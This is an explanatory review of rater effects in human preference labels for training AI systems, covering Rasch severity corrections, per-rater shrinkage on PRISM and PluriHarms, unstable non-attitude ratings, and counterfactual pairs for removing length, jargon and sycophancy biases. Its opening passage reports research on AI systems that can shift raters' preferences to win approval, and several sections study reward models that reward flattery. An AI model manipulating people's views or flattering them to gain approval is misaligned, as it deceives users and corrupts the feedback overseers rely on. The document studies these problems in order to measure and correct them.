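
A system that maximizes the reader's final approval will choose outrage, because 9 is higher than 7. Scoring everything by the reader's original taste would prevent this, but it would give a system no credit for introducing someone to music they later came to love. Another option is to act only when the reader would approve under both the original taste and the new one, which could rule out almost anything that changes a person. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for and found that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. They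 also show that existing training methods can reward questionable influence.

Collecting a second approval label after a delay can separate lasting changes of mind from passing ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A delayed label would leave out most of this influence, but it might also leave out useful things the rater had learned and then forgotten.

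The developer can also look at what changed the rater's mind. If the response relied on false claims, the earlier preference is better to train on. If the claims were true, the case for training on the later preference is stronger because it is better informed, unless the system left out facts that favored the other side.

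## Adjusting for leniency among fifteen raters of news summaries

Whichever of a rater's preferences a developer decides to train on, the rater's scores also reflect how lenient or severe the rater is. Exam boards have the same problem, because a student's mark depends partly on which examiner reads the essay. They often correct for it with a statistical method called the many-facet Rasch model. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies this method to the scores that 15 people gave to news summaries, most of them written by AI.

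### The many-facet Rasch model

The model predicts how likely a rater is to give each possible score. For output $n$, item $i$, rater $j$ and score $k$,

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}.$$

The left side is the log-odds that the rater gives a score of $k$ rather than the score just below it. It depends on four things:

- $\theta_n$ is the quality of the output.
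- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the item, where an item is one of the questions that raters answer about each output. If raters give top marks for clarity more freely than for coverage, coverage is the more difficult item.
- $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity, which is negative for a lenient rater. It is the rater offset with its sign reversed, measured in log-odds instead of points.
- $\tau_{jk}$ is a threshold, which measures how reluctant this rater is to move up from a score of $k-1$ to $k$.

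Suppose Gina is lenient, with a severity of −1, and Hugo is severe, with a severity of +1. Both rate overall quality from 1 to 7. The item has a difficulty of 0, and both raters have thresholds of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. For a summary of quality 0, Gina's log-odds of giving a 5 rather than a 4 are 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so she is 1.6 times as likely to give the 5. Hugo's are 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so he is 4.5 times as likely to give the 4.

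With these thresholds, the expected score is roughly 4 plus the summary's quality minus the rater's severity, except near the ends of the scale. Working backwards from a score gives an estimate of quality:

| Summary | Rater | Score | Estimated quality | Score expected from an average rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gina | 5 | 5 − 4 − 1 = 0 | 4 |
| B | Hugo | 4 | 4 − 4 + 1 = +1 | 5 |

Summary A got the higher score, but B is probably better. Single scores are noisy, so the method works best when each estimate uses several scores.

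The thresholds allow for another habit, *centrality*, which is the tendency to stay near the middle of the scale. A rater with this habit gives a 6 only to an excellent summary and a 2 only to a terrible one, so the rater's thresholds lie far apart. Suppose Ines has an average severity of 0, but her thresholds are twice as far apart as Gina's and Hugo's. She would give a good summary (quality +2) about 5 and a poor one (−2) about 3, where a rater with the usual thresholds would give 5.9 and 2.1. Subtracting a constant from her scores can't undo this squeezing. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, with larger values meaning more centrality. (One sentence in their paper has this backwards.)

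These corrections can change exam results. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), by Thomas Eckes, analyses a foreign-language writing test with 18 raters. One candidate averaged 4.33 but had drawn the two most severe raters. The adjusted score was 4.84, enough to move the candidate from level 4 to level 5, the highest. Another candidate, who had two lenient raters, fell from 4.50 to 4.12 and from level 5 to level 4. Overall, 53 candidates, about one in six, would have changed level.

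### Fifteen raters and nineteen systems

The summaries came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early test of RLHF at OpenAI. The researchers trained language models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. These models' news summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news, which made the two hard to compare directly. The raters therefore scored each summary separately, from 1 to 7, on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

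The dataset has 6,312 ratings of 19 "systems". Seventeen are AI models, and the other two are the human-written reference summaries and a baseline called lead-3, which copies the article's first three sentences.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish first checked how well raters agreed on the 371 summaries that at least two people had scored. They used weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and counts large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. The values are low partly because most raters gave so many 7s. When nearly all scores are the same, raters can match often and still do little better than chance. On accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

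Most raters had severities near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also stayed unusually close to the middle of the scale. Estimates for the same rater varied from system to system, and some were based on few ratings.

### How the ranking changed

T5, a model trained on news summaries, had the highest average score of the AI systems. It scored higher than the human-written references but lower than lead-3. Another model trained on news came second among the AI systems, and the larger of OpenAI's two main human-feedback systems came third. On overall quality alone, the original averages were 6.23 for lead-3, 5.92 for T5, 5.54 for the references, 5.25 for the larger feedback system and 4.86 for the smaller one.

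Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then estimated quality with two models. The simpler one, which has no rater terms, moved the larger feedback system up to second among the AI systems. The many-facet model, which includes rater severity and centrality, ranked both feedback systems above all the other AI systems and the human references. They conclude that some systems look strong only because lenient raters scored them, and that a developer who relies on plain averages might pick the wrong one.

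This is a large change, given that the smaller feedback system had trailed the references by almost 0.7 points on overall quality. Whether the change is credible depends on how the ratings link the raters and the systems.

### Why raters must overlap

A severity estimate needs outputs that several raters have scored. If Gina and Hugo score the same 40 summaries and Gina's scores average two points higher, the gap must come from the raters. If they score different summaries, Gina may be more lenient or her summaries may have been better.

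Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, part of the manual for a program that fits these models, gives a small example. Two judges score Anne, Betty and Chris for creativity, and two other judges score David, Edward, Fred and George. Betty has the highest average, 6.3, while George leads the second group with 5.3. Nobody can tell from these scores whether Betty is more creative than George or had more lenient judges. Add any number $c$ to the severity of the first two judges and to the creativity of the three people they scored, and every prediction stays the same:

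$$(\theta_n + c) - (\rho_j + c) = \theta_n - \rho_j.$$

More scores from the same judges for the same people wouldn't help. To get an answer, an analyst has to assume, for example, that the two pairs of judges are equally severe on average or that the two groups of people are equally creative. Random assignment of people to judges would make the second assumption reasonable.

Raters can be linked indirectly. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, each of 99 raters heard four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next. The last rater shared two pieces with the first, so the chain connected everyone. But if the links are sparse, the network can split. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, a study of a British clinical exam for doctors, found that all 142,030 marks formed one connected network, but the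 marks from one pair of exam sittings, on their own, split into 19 separate groups.

When most outputs get only one rating, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend having every rater also score the same set of responses, called a linking set. A developer could mix 50 shared responses into each rater's work. If a rater's scores vary randomly by about one point, 50 responses would give an estimate of that rater's offset from the group with a standard error of about 0.14 points. For 100 raters, this would take 5,000 labels. Choices between two responses don't need a linking set to correct for leniency, because the rater's offset applies to both responses and cancels.

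In thumbs-up data from chatbots, two users seldom rate the same response, so a per-user baseline can't tell a generous user from one who gets good responses.

### Nineteen separate scales

The summary ratings link the raters, because many of them scored the same summaries or different summaries of the same article. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the many-facet model separately to each system's ratings. Each fit has its own zero point, so a quality of 1 for T5 needn't mean the same as a quality of 1 for a feedback system. They don't report putting the 19 fits on a common scale.

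The Council of Europe chapter follows a common convention of setting a scale's zero so that the thresholds average zero. Suppose raters never give one system less than 4 but give another system every score from 1 to 7. If the analyst drops the unused scores, the zero for the first system falls near a score of 5.5, and the zero for the second near 4. If both systems average 5.5, the first gets a quality of about 0 and the second about 1.5, even though raters liked them equally. This error would favor systems that get some low scores. It could help explain why the feedback systems overtook T5, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't say where they set the zero.

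Leniency is also unlikely to explain such a large change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a lenient rater would have raised every system's average by about the same amount and left the ranking much the same.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried adding the system to the model as its own facet, but they couldn't estimate that version. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* describes a similar problem with a model that has one term for John and another for being male, because the data can't show how to divide John's ability between the two. The manual's solution is to leave out the gender term, estimate each student's ability, and then average the male students' estimates. Here, each summary comes from only one system, so its quality could be attributed to either the summary or the system. An analyst could use the same solution by fitting one model to all the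 summaries, with one severity for each rater, and then averaging the quality estimates for each system. If the feedback systems still scored higher than the references, the case for them would be much stronger.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. Many summaries had only one rater, so any error in estimating that rater's severity directly affects the summary's estimated quality. The four-item scale is also short for this kind of model. And there is no outside measure of quality for checking whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate than the original.

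Other evidence also suggests that the plain averages underrated the larger feedback system. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that this system scored higher than the human references once the researchers controlled for length. But a preference for longer summaries is a bias tied to content, and adjusting for severity doesn't remove it if raters share it. The adjustment also doesn't remove leniency that all raters share, because it measures each rater only against the others.

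### Language models on a human severity scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the many-facet model to compare AI raters with people on the same scale. They started from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values estimated from the human answers. They then had nine language models rate 70 of the comments and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds.

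Here, a severe rater is one who is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, with scores ranging from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's odds of choosing the next more hateful answer are 3.6 times those of a rater at zero. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, and so closer to people.

Sachdeva and Boudol also let severity depend on the group that a comment was about. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity would predict, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than it would predict. A developer could add a similar term to a model of approval labels to find raters who reward agreement with the user more than other raters do.

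Their most useful warning is that raters can agree closely even when the scale isn't working. On a working five-point scale, each step up should take a more hateful comment than the last, so the thresholds between answers should rise in order. For the questions about dehumanizing language, violence and genocide, the AI raters' thresholds were out of order. When that happens, raters tend to skip some of the answers in between. Yet on the violence question, the nine models agreed well with one another (0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Raters who all jump from "disagree" to "strongly agree" at the same point will agree closely, but they are effectively answering yes or no. A developer who treats their answers as five even steps will misread them. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend merging the answer options that don't work.

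Raters can also agree and all be wrong. In the Council of Europe chapter, the two most severe examiners agreed closely with each other because both marked harshly. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which introduced the corpus, points out that a biased assessment can be highly reliable if raters share the bias. Its method requires each rater to be consistent and estimates steady differences in severity. A developer who dismisses raters for disagreeing with the majority may therefore lose people whose scores only needed adjusting.

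Adjusting for severity doesn't make AI raters interchangeable with human ones. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the many-facet model separately to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and by 17 AI raters. The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37, or 0.69 with only the expert humans and the larger AI models. The researchers also measured how far the scores for each summary and question differed from the fitted model's predictions. These deviations correlated at only 0.09 between people and AI raters. AI raters had particular trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its article, while people had more trouble with coherence. The AI raters were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may match people more closely.

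## Personal rating scales and repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

A rater's severity is hard to estimate when nobody else has scored the same responses, as is usual in chatbot data. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses a preference model that scores every response as a common reference, and estimates how each rater's scores relate to the model's. This requires a fair number of scores from each identifiable rater, which few public datasets offer. Raj relies mainly on two that do.

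### Two datasets with identifiable raters

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to chat with 21 language models. People chose their own topics, though the instructions steered some conversations towards values and others towards controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the person couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, and the person rated two of its answers at every later turn. This produced 68,371 scored responses in 8,011 conversations.

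The scores cluster at 1, at 100, and at 50, where the slider starts. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people than choices are.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans score the same 150 requests to an AI system, many of them borderline. Raters judged how harmful a helpful answer would be on a scale from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with trafficking children. These labels describe requests rather than responses, but raters can be generous or severe on this scale too.

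In PRISM, then, nearly every rater judged different material, while in PluriHarms they all judged the same material.

### Fitting a rater's scale and shrinking it

Raj's method is called PEBS, for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It gives each rater $j$ a straight line that converts the preference model's score $r$ into that person's score:

$$s = \beta_j + \alpha_j r + \text{noise}.$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of points the rater adds for each extra unit of $r$. Raj measures $r$ relative to the average of the responses this rater scored, so the offset $\beta_j$, the rater's baseline, is the rater's average score.

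A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable. Raj therefore moves each rater's offset part of the way back towards the average rater's:

$$\beta_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega\,\beta_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega)\,\beta^{\text{average}}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}.$$

$\tau^2$ is the variance of true offsets across raters, and $V$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. For an offset based on $n$ ratings, $V$ is the noise variance divided by $n$, so the weight $\omega$ is small for someone with few ratings and approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The slope is weighted the same way, with its own $\tau^2$ and with $V$ also divided by the variance of $r$.

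On PRISM, Raj estimates a noise standard deviation of 23.5 points and a $\tau^2$ of 115.7 for offsets, so raters' baselines have a standard deviation of about 11 points. For slopes, $\tau^2$ is 26.2.

Suppose Jana has given 10 ratings that average 80, and her scores rise by 18 points for each unit of $r$. The average rater has an offset of 60 and a slope of 10. If $r$ has a variance of 1, $V$ is $23.5^2/10 = 55.2$ for both the offset and the slope. The weight on Jana's own offset is 115.7/(115.7 + 55.2) = 0.68, and the weight on her own slope is 26.2/(26.2 + 55.2) = 0.32.

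| Line | Offset | Slope | Predicted score at $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rater | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Jana's own ratings | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| Jana after shrinkage | 73.5 | 12.6 | 86.1 |

With 60 ratings, the weights would rise to 0.93 and 0.74, and her line would stay much closer to her own data.

### Errors on held-out ratings

Raj hid a fifth of each rater's PRISM scores at a time, fitted the lines to the rest, and predicted the hidden scores for 1,394 raters.

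| Method | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Preference model with no adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrunk personal lines had an error 8.58% lower than a single shared line. Most of that improvement came from giving people their own lines, and shrinkage added only 0.4 points. Shrinkage matters more for people with few ratings. Shrunk lines start to have a lower error than the shared line at five ratings per person, whereas unshrunk lines need about 20 to match it.

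Predictions got worse for 28% of raters. Raj warns that the method can pull its estimate for a rater with few ratings and truly unusual standards too far towards the average, which is a concern if minority groups supply fewer ratings.

The gain also fell to 5.88% when Raj tested each line on a conversation not used to fit it, so some of the original gain probably came from information about how a particular conversation was going. A rival method that sorts users into learned types did better on this stricter test, with a gain of 8.13%.

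On PluriHarms, the error fell by 9.66%, but correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse. The reason is unclear. Correcting the offsets should help on its own if raters differ in how high they score the same requests.

The method failed badly in some tests on HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored responses. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated its five scoring categories, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. Using preference models trained on the coherence scores, the method reduced the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The result with Mistral-Small was inconclusive. The Llama and Yi models gave nearly the same coherence score to every response, which may explain the failures, because a slope fitted to a very narrow range of $r$ is unreliable. Raj treats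 the narrow range only as a warning sign. On PRISM and PluriHarms, the method reduced the error with all three preference models that Raj tried.

### A gain that needs no measure of quality

When Raj retrained the four HelpSteer2 models on verbosity instead, the error on coherence fell by 42% to 43% for all four, although none had been trained to score coherence. The human ratings in PRISM showed a similar pattern. Correcting only their offsets gave a gain of 7.46%, compared with 8.58% for the full correction, and correcting offsets still helped when Raj shuffled the preference model's scores so that they no longer matched the responses. Only the gain from slopes, about one percentage point, required a real measure of quality.

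So the method mostly learns that people who have given high scores will keep giving them. This helps predict scores but doesn't help identify which responses are good.

There is also a limit to how much personal averages can help. The shared line's error of 25.52 points corresponds to a squared error of about 651, of which differences in offset account for roughly 116. Removing these differences perfectly would still leave an error of about 23 points, which is 9% lower. The remaining error comes from noise and from people liking different things.

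A richer personal model can capture some of those differences in taste. Li and colleagues showed the language model GPT-4.1 100 of one person's PluriHarms ratings and asked it to predict that person's other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. Examples can show that someone worries about privacy but not about crude humor, a distinction that an offset and a slope can't represent.

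A developer also cannot replace a rater's own history with demographic information. In PRISM, Raj found that gender was the only one of six characteristics with a reliable link to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that raters' backgrounds and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

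### Why the order of responses stays the same

If the preference model scores one response 0.5 and another 0.2, Jana's line converts those scores to 79.8 and 76.0, and the average rater's line converts them to 65 and 62. The first response scores higher on both lines because any line with a positive slope keeps the order. Raj proves this in general. On PRISM, one of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, and the model picked the response that raters preferred in 68.34% of pairs both before and after the correction.

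The correction can still change how confident the preference model is in each choice. The average Bradley–Terry penalty on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, though the penalty on a typical pair hardly changed. The improvement must have come from the slopes, because a rater's offset cancels within a pair. Raj instead attributes it to a minority of raters with unusual offsets.

Adjusting for leniency can still change a ranking of AI systems, as it did for Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's news summaries. Raj's proof is about how one rater's line orders a set of responses. A ranking of systems usually averages scores from many raters, and lenient raters may score some systems more often than others.

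Suppose system A has a quality of 60 and system B a quality of 65. A lenient rater adds 10 points to every rating, and a severe rater subtracts 10. The lenient rater rates 80 of A's responses and 20 of B's, while the severe rater rates 20 of A's and 80 of B's.

| System | Quality | Average rater offset | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +6 | 66 |
| B | 65 | −6 | 59 |

Both raters score B five points higher than A, yet A has the higher average. Subtracting each rater's offset gives B the higher average without changing how either rater ranks the two.

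In PRISM, the opening answers came from models chosen at random, so each model should get a similar mix of lenient and severe raters. After the first turn, the mix may differ between models, because each model continues only with the people who gave it their highest score.

### Habit or satisfaction

As with thumbs-up data, a PRISM rater with a high average score may be generous or may have received good answers. Answer quality probably did vary. Kirk and colleagues found that people gave much lower scores to refusals, and lower scores to answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Someone who asked about abortion probably received more of these answers than someone who asked for recipes, and so would look like a harsher rater.

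The length of a conversation also affects the offset, because average scores rise after the first turn, once people are talking to their favorite model. Suppose everyone gives 60 to opening answers and 75 to later ones. A person who stops after the second turn rates four opening answers and two later ones, averaging 65. A person who continues to the tenth turn rates four opening answers and 18 later ones, averaging about 72. Their offsets differ by about seven points even though they score answers the same way.

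The cause of a person's offset may not matter for predicting their next score, since someone who keeps asking for recipes will probably keep being satisfied. It matters when a developer subtracts the offset from the labels before training, because good answers would end up with lower scores than they deserve.

PluriHarms avoids half of this problem because everyone scored the same requests. But when one rater scores higher than another, we still can't tell from the data whether that person just favors high numbers or considers the requests more dangerous. The examples at 0 and 100 should reduce differences in how people use the numbers, but raters had to decide for themselves where everything in between belonged.

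### The same person, the same answer, a different score

An offset and a slope describe a stable way of scoring, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many raters have one. Their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning builds on work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers changed almost at random. Converse concluded that these people had no attitude to report, and survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

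Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types and propose a different treatment for each. Each example consists of two or more scores that one PRISM rater gave to the same answer.

| Type | Example | Scores | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Drop the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask a better question |
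| Measurement artifact: the rating process went wrong | A reply that just repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, sometimes still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 | Train on it |

They found 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

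These cases show that some scores are unstable, but the classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classed every unstable score for a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude. Some cases may have simpler explanations. The greeting may have scored 50 because the rater never moved the slider. PRISM also shows up to four opening answers together, so a plain greeting might score 100 beside three poor ones and much lower beside a charming one.

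The paper's broader estimate for PRISM, that the typical rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs, is less convincing. The researchers matched pairs by the similarity of the prompts, and their robustness check includes about 44,000 such pairs. Comparing the four opening answers within each of the 8,011 conversations would produce close to that number, about 48,000. If most of the matched pairs are opening answers from the same conversation, many of the "conflicts" are just people scoring good and bad answers differently.

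### Changing the wording

No rater in PluriHarms scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests with nearly the same meaning and judged three pairs equivalent. On those pairs, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of that request.

The reactor pair may not be equivalent. Its two versions averaged 80 and 65, which suggests that many raters saw a real difference between them. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence. Its two versions averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Some raters scored the first version higher and others the second, as they would if they were reacting to incidental words or were unsure.

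In four other pairs, the researchers thought one request was clearly more harmful than the other. Raters scored the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points in only 7.9% of cases. Most people's harm scores therefore contain some real information, even if the exact numbers are unsteady.

### Do inconsistent raters lean permissive?

Random inconsistency would mostly average out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this inconsistency doesn't, because the less consistent PluriHarms raters also give lower harm scores. To measure consistency, they group the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculate for each rater and theme

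$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}.$$

The random sets contain as many scores as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests.

Raters with a higher ratio tended to give lower average harm scores (correlation −0.65), and the more consistent half of raters scored requests 13 points higher than the other half. The paper also reports that, when a score above 50 counts as harmful, removing the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

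That last figure is hard to match with the paper's appendix. In simulated panels of five, using only the consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), while using only the inconsistent ones changed it on 11 requests. The two total 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the figure may combine them. The paper also does not report how many verdicts would change if half the raters were removed at random.

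A ceiling effect could explain part of the correlation. A rater whose scores are near 100 has little room to vary and so will look consistent. Dividing by the rater's overall variance removes only some of this effect. Suppose Lena and Kofi judge eight requests identically, except that Kofi adds 20 points to each score and cannot go above 100.

| Theme | Lena's scores | Kofi's scores | Lena's ratio | Kofi's ratio |
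|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 80, 90, 100, 100 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Milder requests | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Average | | | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Kofi appears slightly more consistent only because his scores hit the top of the scale. Requests that lenient raters score at 0 would have the opposite effect, so the overall direction depends on whether more scores are near the top or the bottom. Nine of the 14 requests in the wording tests averaged above 50, which suggests that the top matters more, but this sample is small and unrepresentative. A simulation could show how much the ceiling contributes by giving all raters the same judgement and noise, adding their real offsets, capping the scores, and measuring the resulting correlation.

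A bigger problem is that the ratio can penalize raters for distinguishing between requests on the same theme. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests at every level of harm, so requests on the same theme should often get different scores. Someone who gives 100 to every request about children has a ratio of 0 on that theme and looks perfectly consistent, while someone who gives 10 to a question about how a school records grades and 95 to a request for help deceiving a child has a high ratio and looks unreliable. Removing raters with high ratios could remove some of the most careful ones and produce a preference model that treats whole topics as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether such filtering improves preference models.

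The correlation of −0.65 is therefore weak evidence that unstable raters are permissive. A fairer test would use the repeated or reworded items to identify inconsistent raters, then check whether they score the other requests lower.

### Objections to the diagnosis

Preference models already allow for unstable answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person who picks A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a preference is worth learning in many cases where preferences are constructed, but they object that the same formula would also fit someone who has no preference or is reacting to the order of the answers. More elaborate models could give each rater a separate noise level, but the researchers think the four types need different remedies. A developer could use a noise level to decide whether to trust a label less, but not whether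 to rewrite the question.

Inattention is another possible explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on the content and wording. A few careless raters therefore can't be the whole cause, but generally careful people could still have brief lapses, and may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a moral question. The researchers also found that neither demographics nor personality predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't use these traits to screen raters in advance.

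Developers might also object to the cost of checking. The paper's cheapest proposal is to repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. For a job with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. Each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeats for a usable estimate. A developer could also test for sensitivity to wording by writing equivalent versions of 10% to 15% of the items and showing them to different raters.

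Repeated ratings would help with approval bias in particular, because a rater with no real view of a response may approve it out of habit. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency alone doesn't make a label valid. For example, a rater who gives every flattering response a 90 each time they see it will pass any test based on repetition.

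## Removing a known bias from a preference model

Consistency tests and severity adjustments don't remove a taste that raters share. A developer who knows which feature attracts extra approval can instead correct the preference model directly. The developer can subtract a penalty from the score of each response with that feature, as Shapira and colleagues propose for agreement with false beliefs. Other methods change the training pairs, the weight of each label, or how the model calculates scores.

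### Measuring a bias with edited pairs

Ordinary pairs of responses don't reliably show how much one feature affects the scores, because a longer response, for example, usually differs in accuracy and tone as well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses *counterfactual pairs*, in which the two responses differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing these two versions cancels most side effects of rewriting, because both were rewritten.

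One study tested preference models for bias toward length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, using 100 pairs of answers for each. In one sycophantic version, an answer about exercise began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Three people judged each pair. Four preference models, all trained on the public Skywork preference data, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people.

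The averages combine very different rates. The models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but only 12.6% of the time for lists, because people liked lists too.

Part of the models' bias probably came from the training data. When only one response in a Skywork pair used a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these preferences to human annotators, but annotators didn't choose the winner in some of the pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet point out in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) that one part of Skywork pairs a response from a model trained to follow instructions with one from a model that has only learned to predict text, and treats the first as the winner. Some of the bias in the data may therefore reflect how people assembled it rather than what raters like.

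A high rate of disagreement doesn't always mean bias. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so a model that chose at random would have disagreed with them on half the pairs. The real models disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs, yet chose the sycophantic version less often than people did. Much of that disagreement could come from noise in the human judgements or the models' scores.

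### Training on counterfactual pairs

To correct a bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and told GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They kept the original preference labels and trained the preference models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The rise for sycophancy is about four pairs in 100, so it could be chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain both increases as overcorrection, since the models had not originally favored lists or sycophancy more than people did. The models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a general test of preference models.

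The design of the pairs makes overcorrection likely. In the earlier example, a correction is 0.5 points better than a response that agrees with a user's false claim, but the preference model adds a bonus to the agreeing response. The table shows the training penalty under the Bradley–Terry model for a pair in which the correction wins.

| Bonus for agreement | Predicted chance that the correction wins | Training penalty |
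|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 43% | 0.85 |
| 0 | 62% | 0.47 |
| −1.0 | 82% | 0.20 |

Removing the bonus lowers the penalty, as intended. But the penalty keeps falling when the bonus becomes negative, so these pairs alone would teach the model to mark down agreement even when the user is right. Only the rest of the training data counteracts this. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal by Moya and colleagues that would provide a stopping point by adding pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the unwanted feature and labeling them as ties. The penalty on a tie is lowest when the bonus is exactly zero.

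Agreement with the human majority is also the wrong goal when raters share the bias. If people choose flattery half the time and the developer wants less of it, a successful correction should lower the model's agreement with them. Comparing the model with the human majority is useful for jargon and vagueness, which the models favored and people didn't. For sycophancy, a developer needs another standard, such as whether the user's claim was true.

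### Tracing a bias to particular labels

Counterfactual pairs leave the original labels as they are. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, try to find the labels that taught the model the bias. An *influence function* estimates how a trained model would change if one label counted slightly more. For label $i$, they calculate

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i.$$

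Here $\ell_i$ is the training penalty on the label, and $L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the total penalty on a small set of labels that the developer trusts. $\nabla$ is the rate at which a penalty changes as the model's internal settings change. $H$ measures how sharply the overall training penalty curves, which determines how far the settings would move. A positive $I_i$ means that giving the label more weight would make the model fit the trusted set worse.

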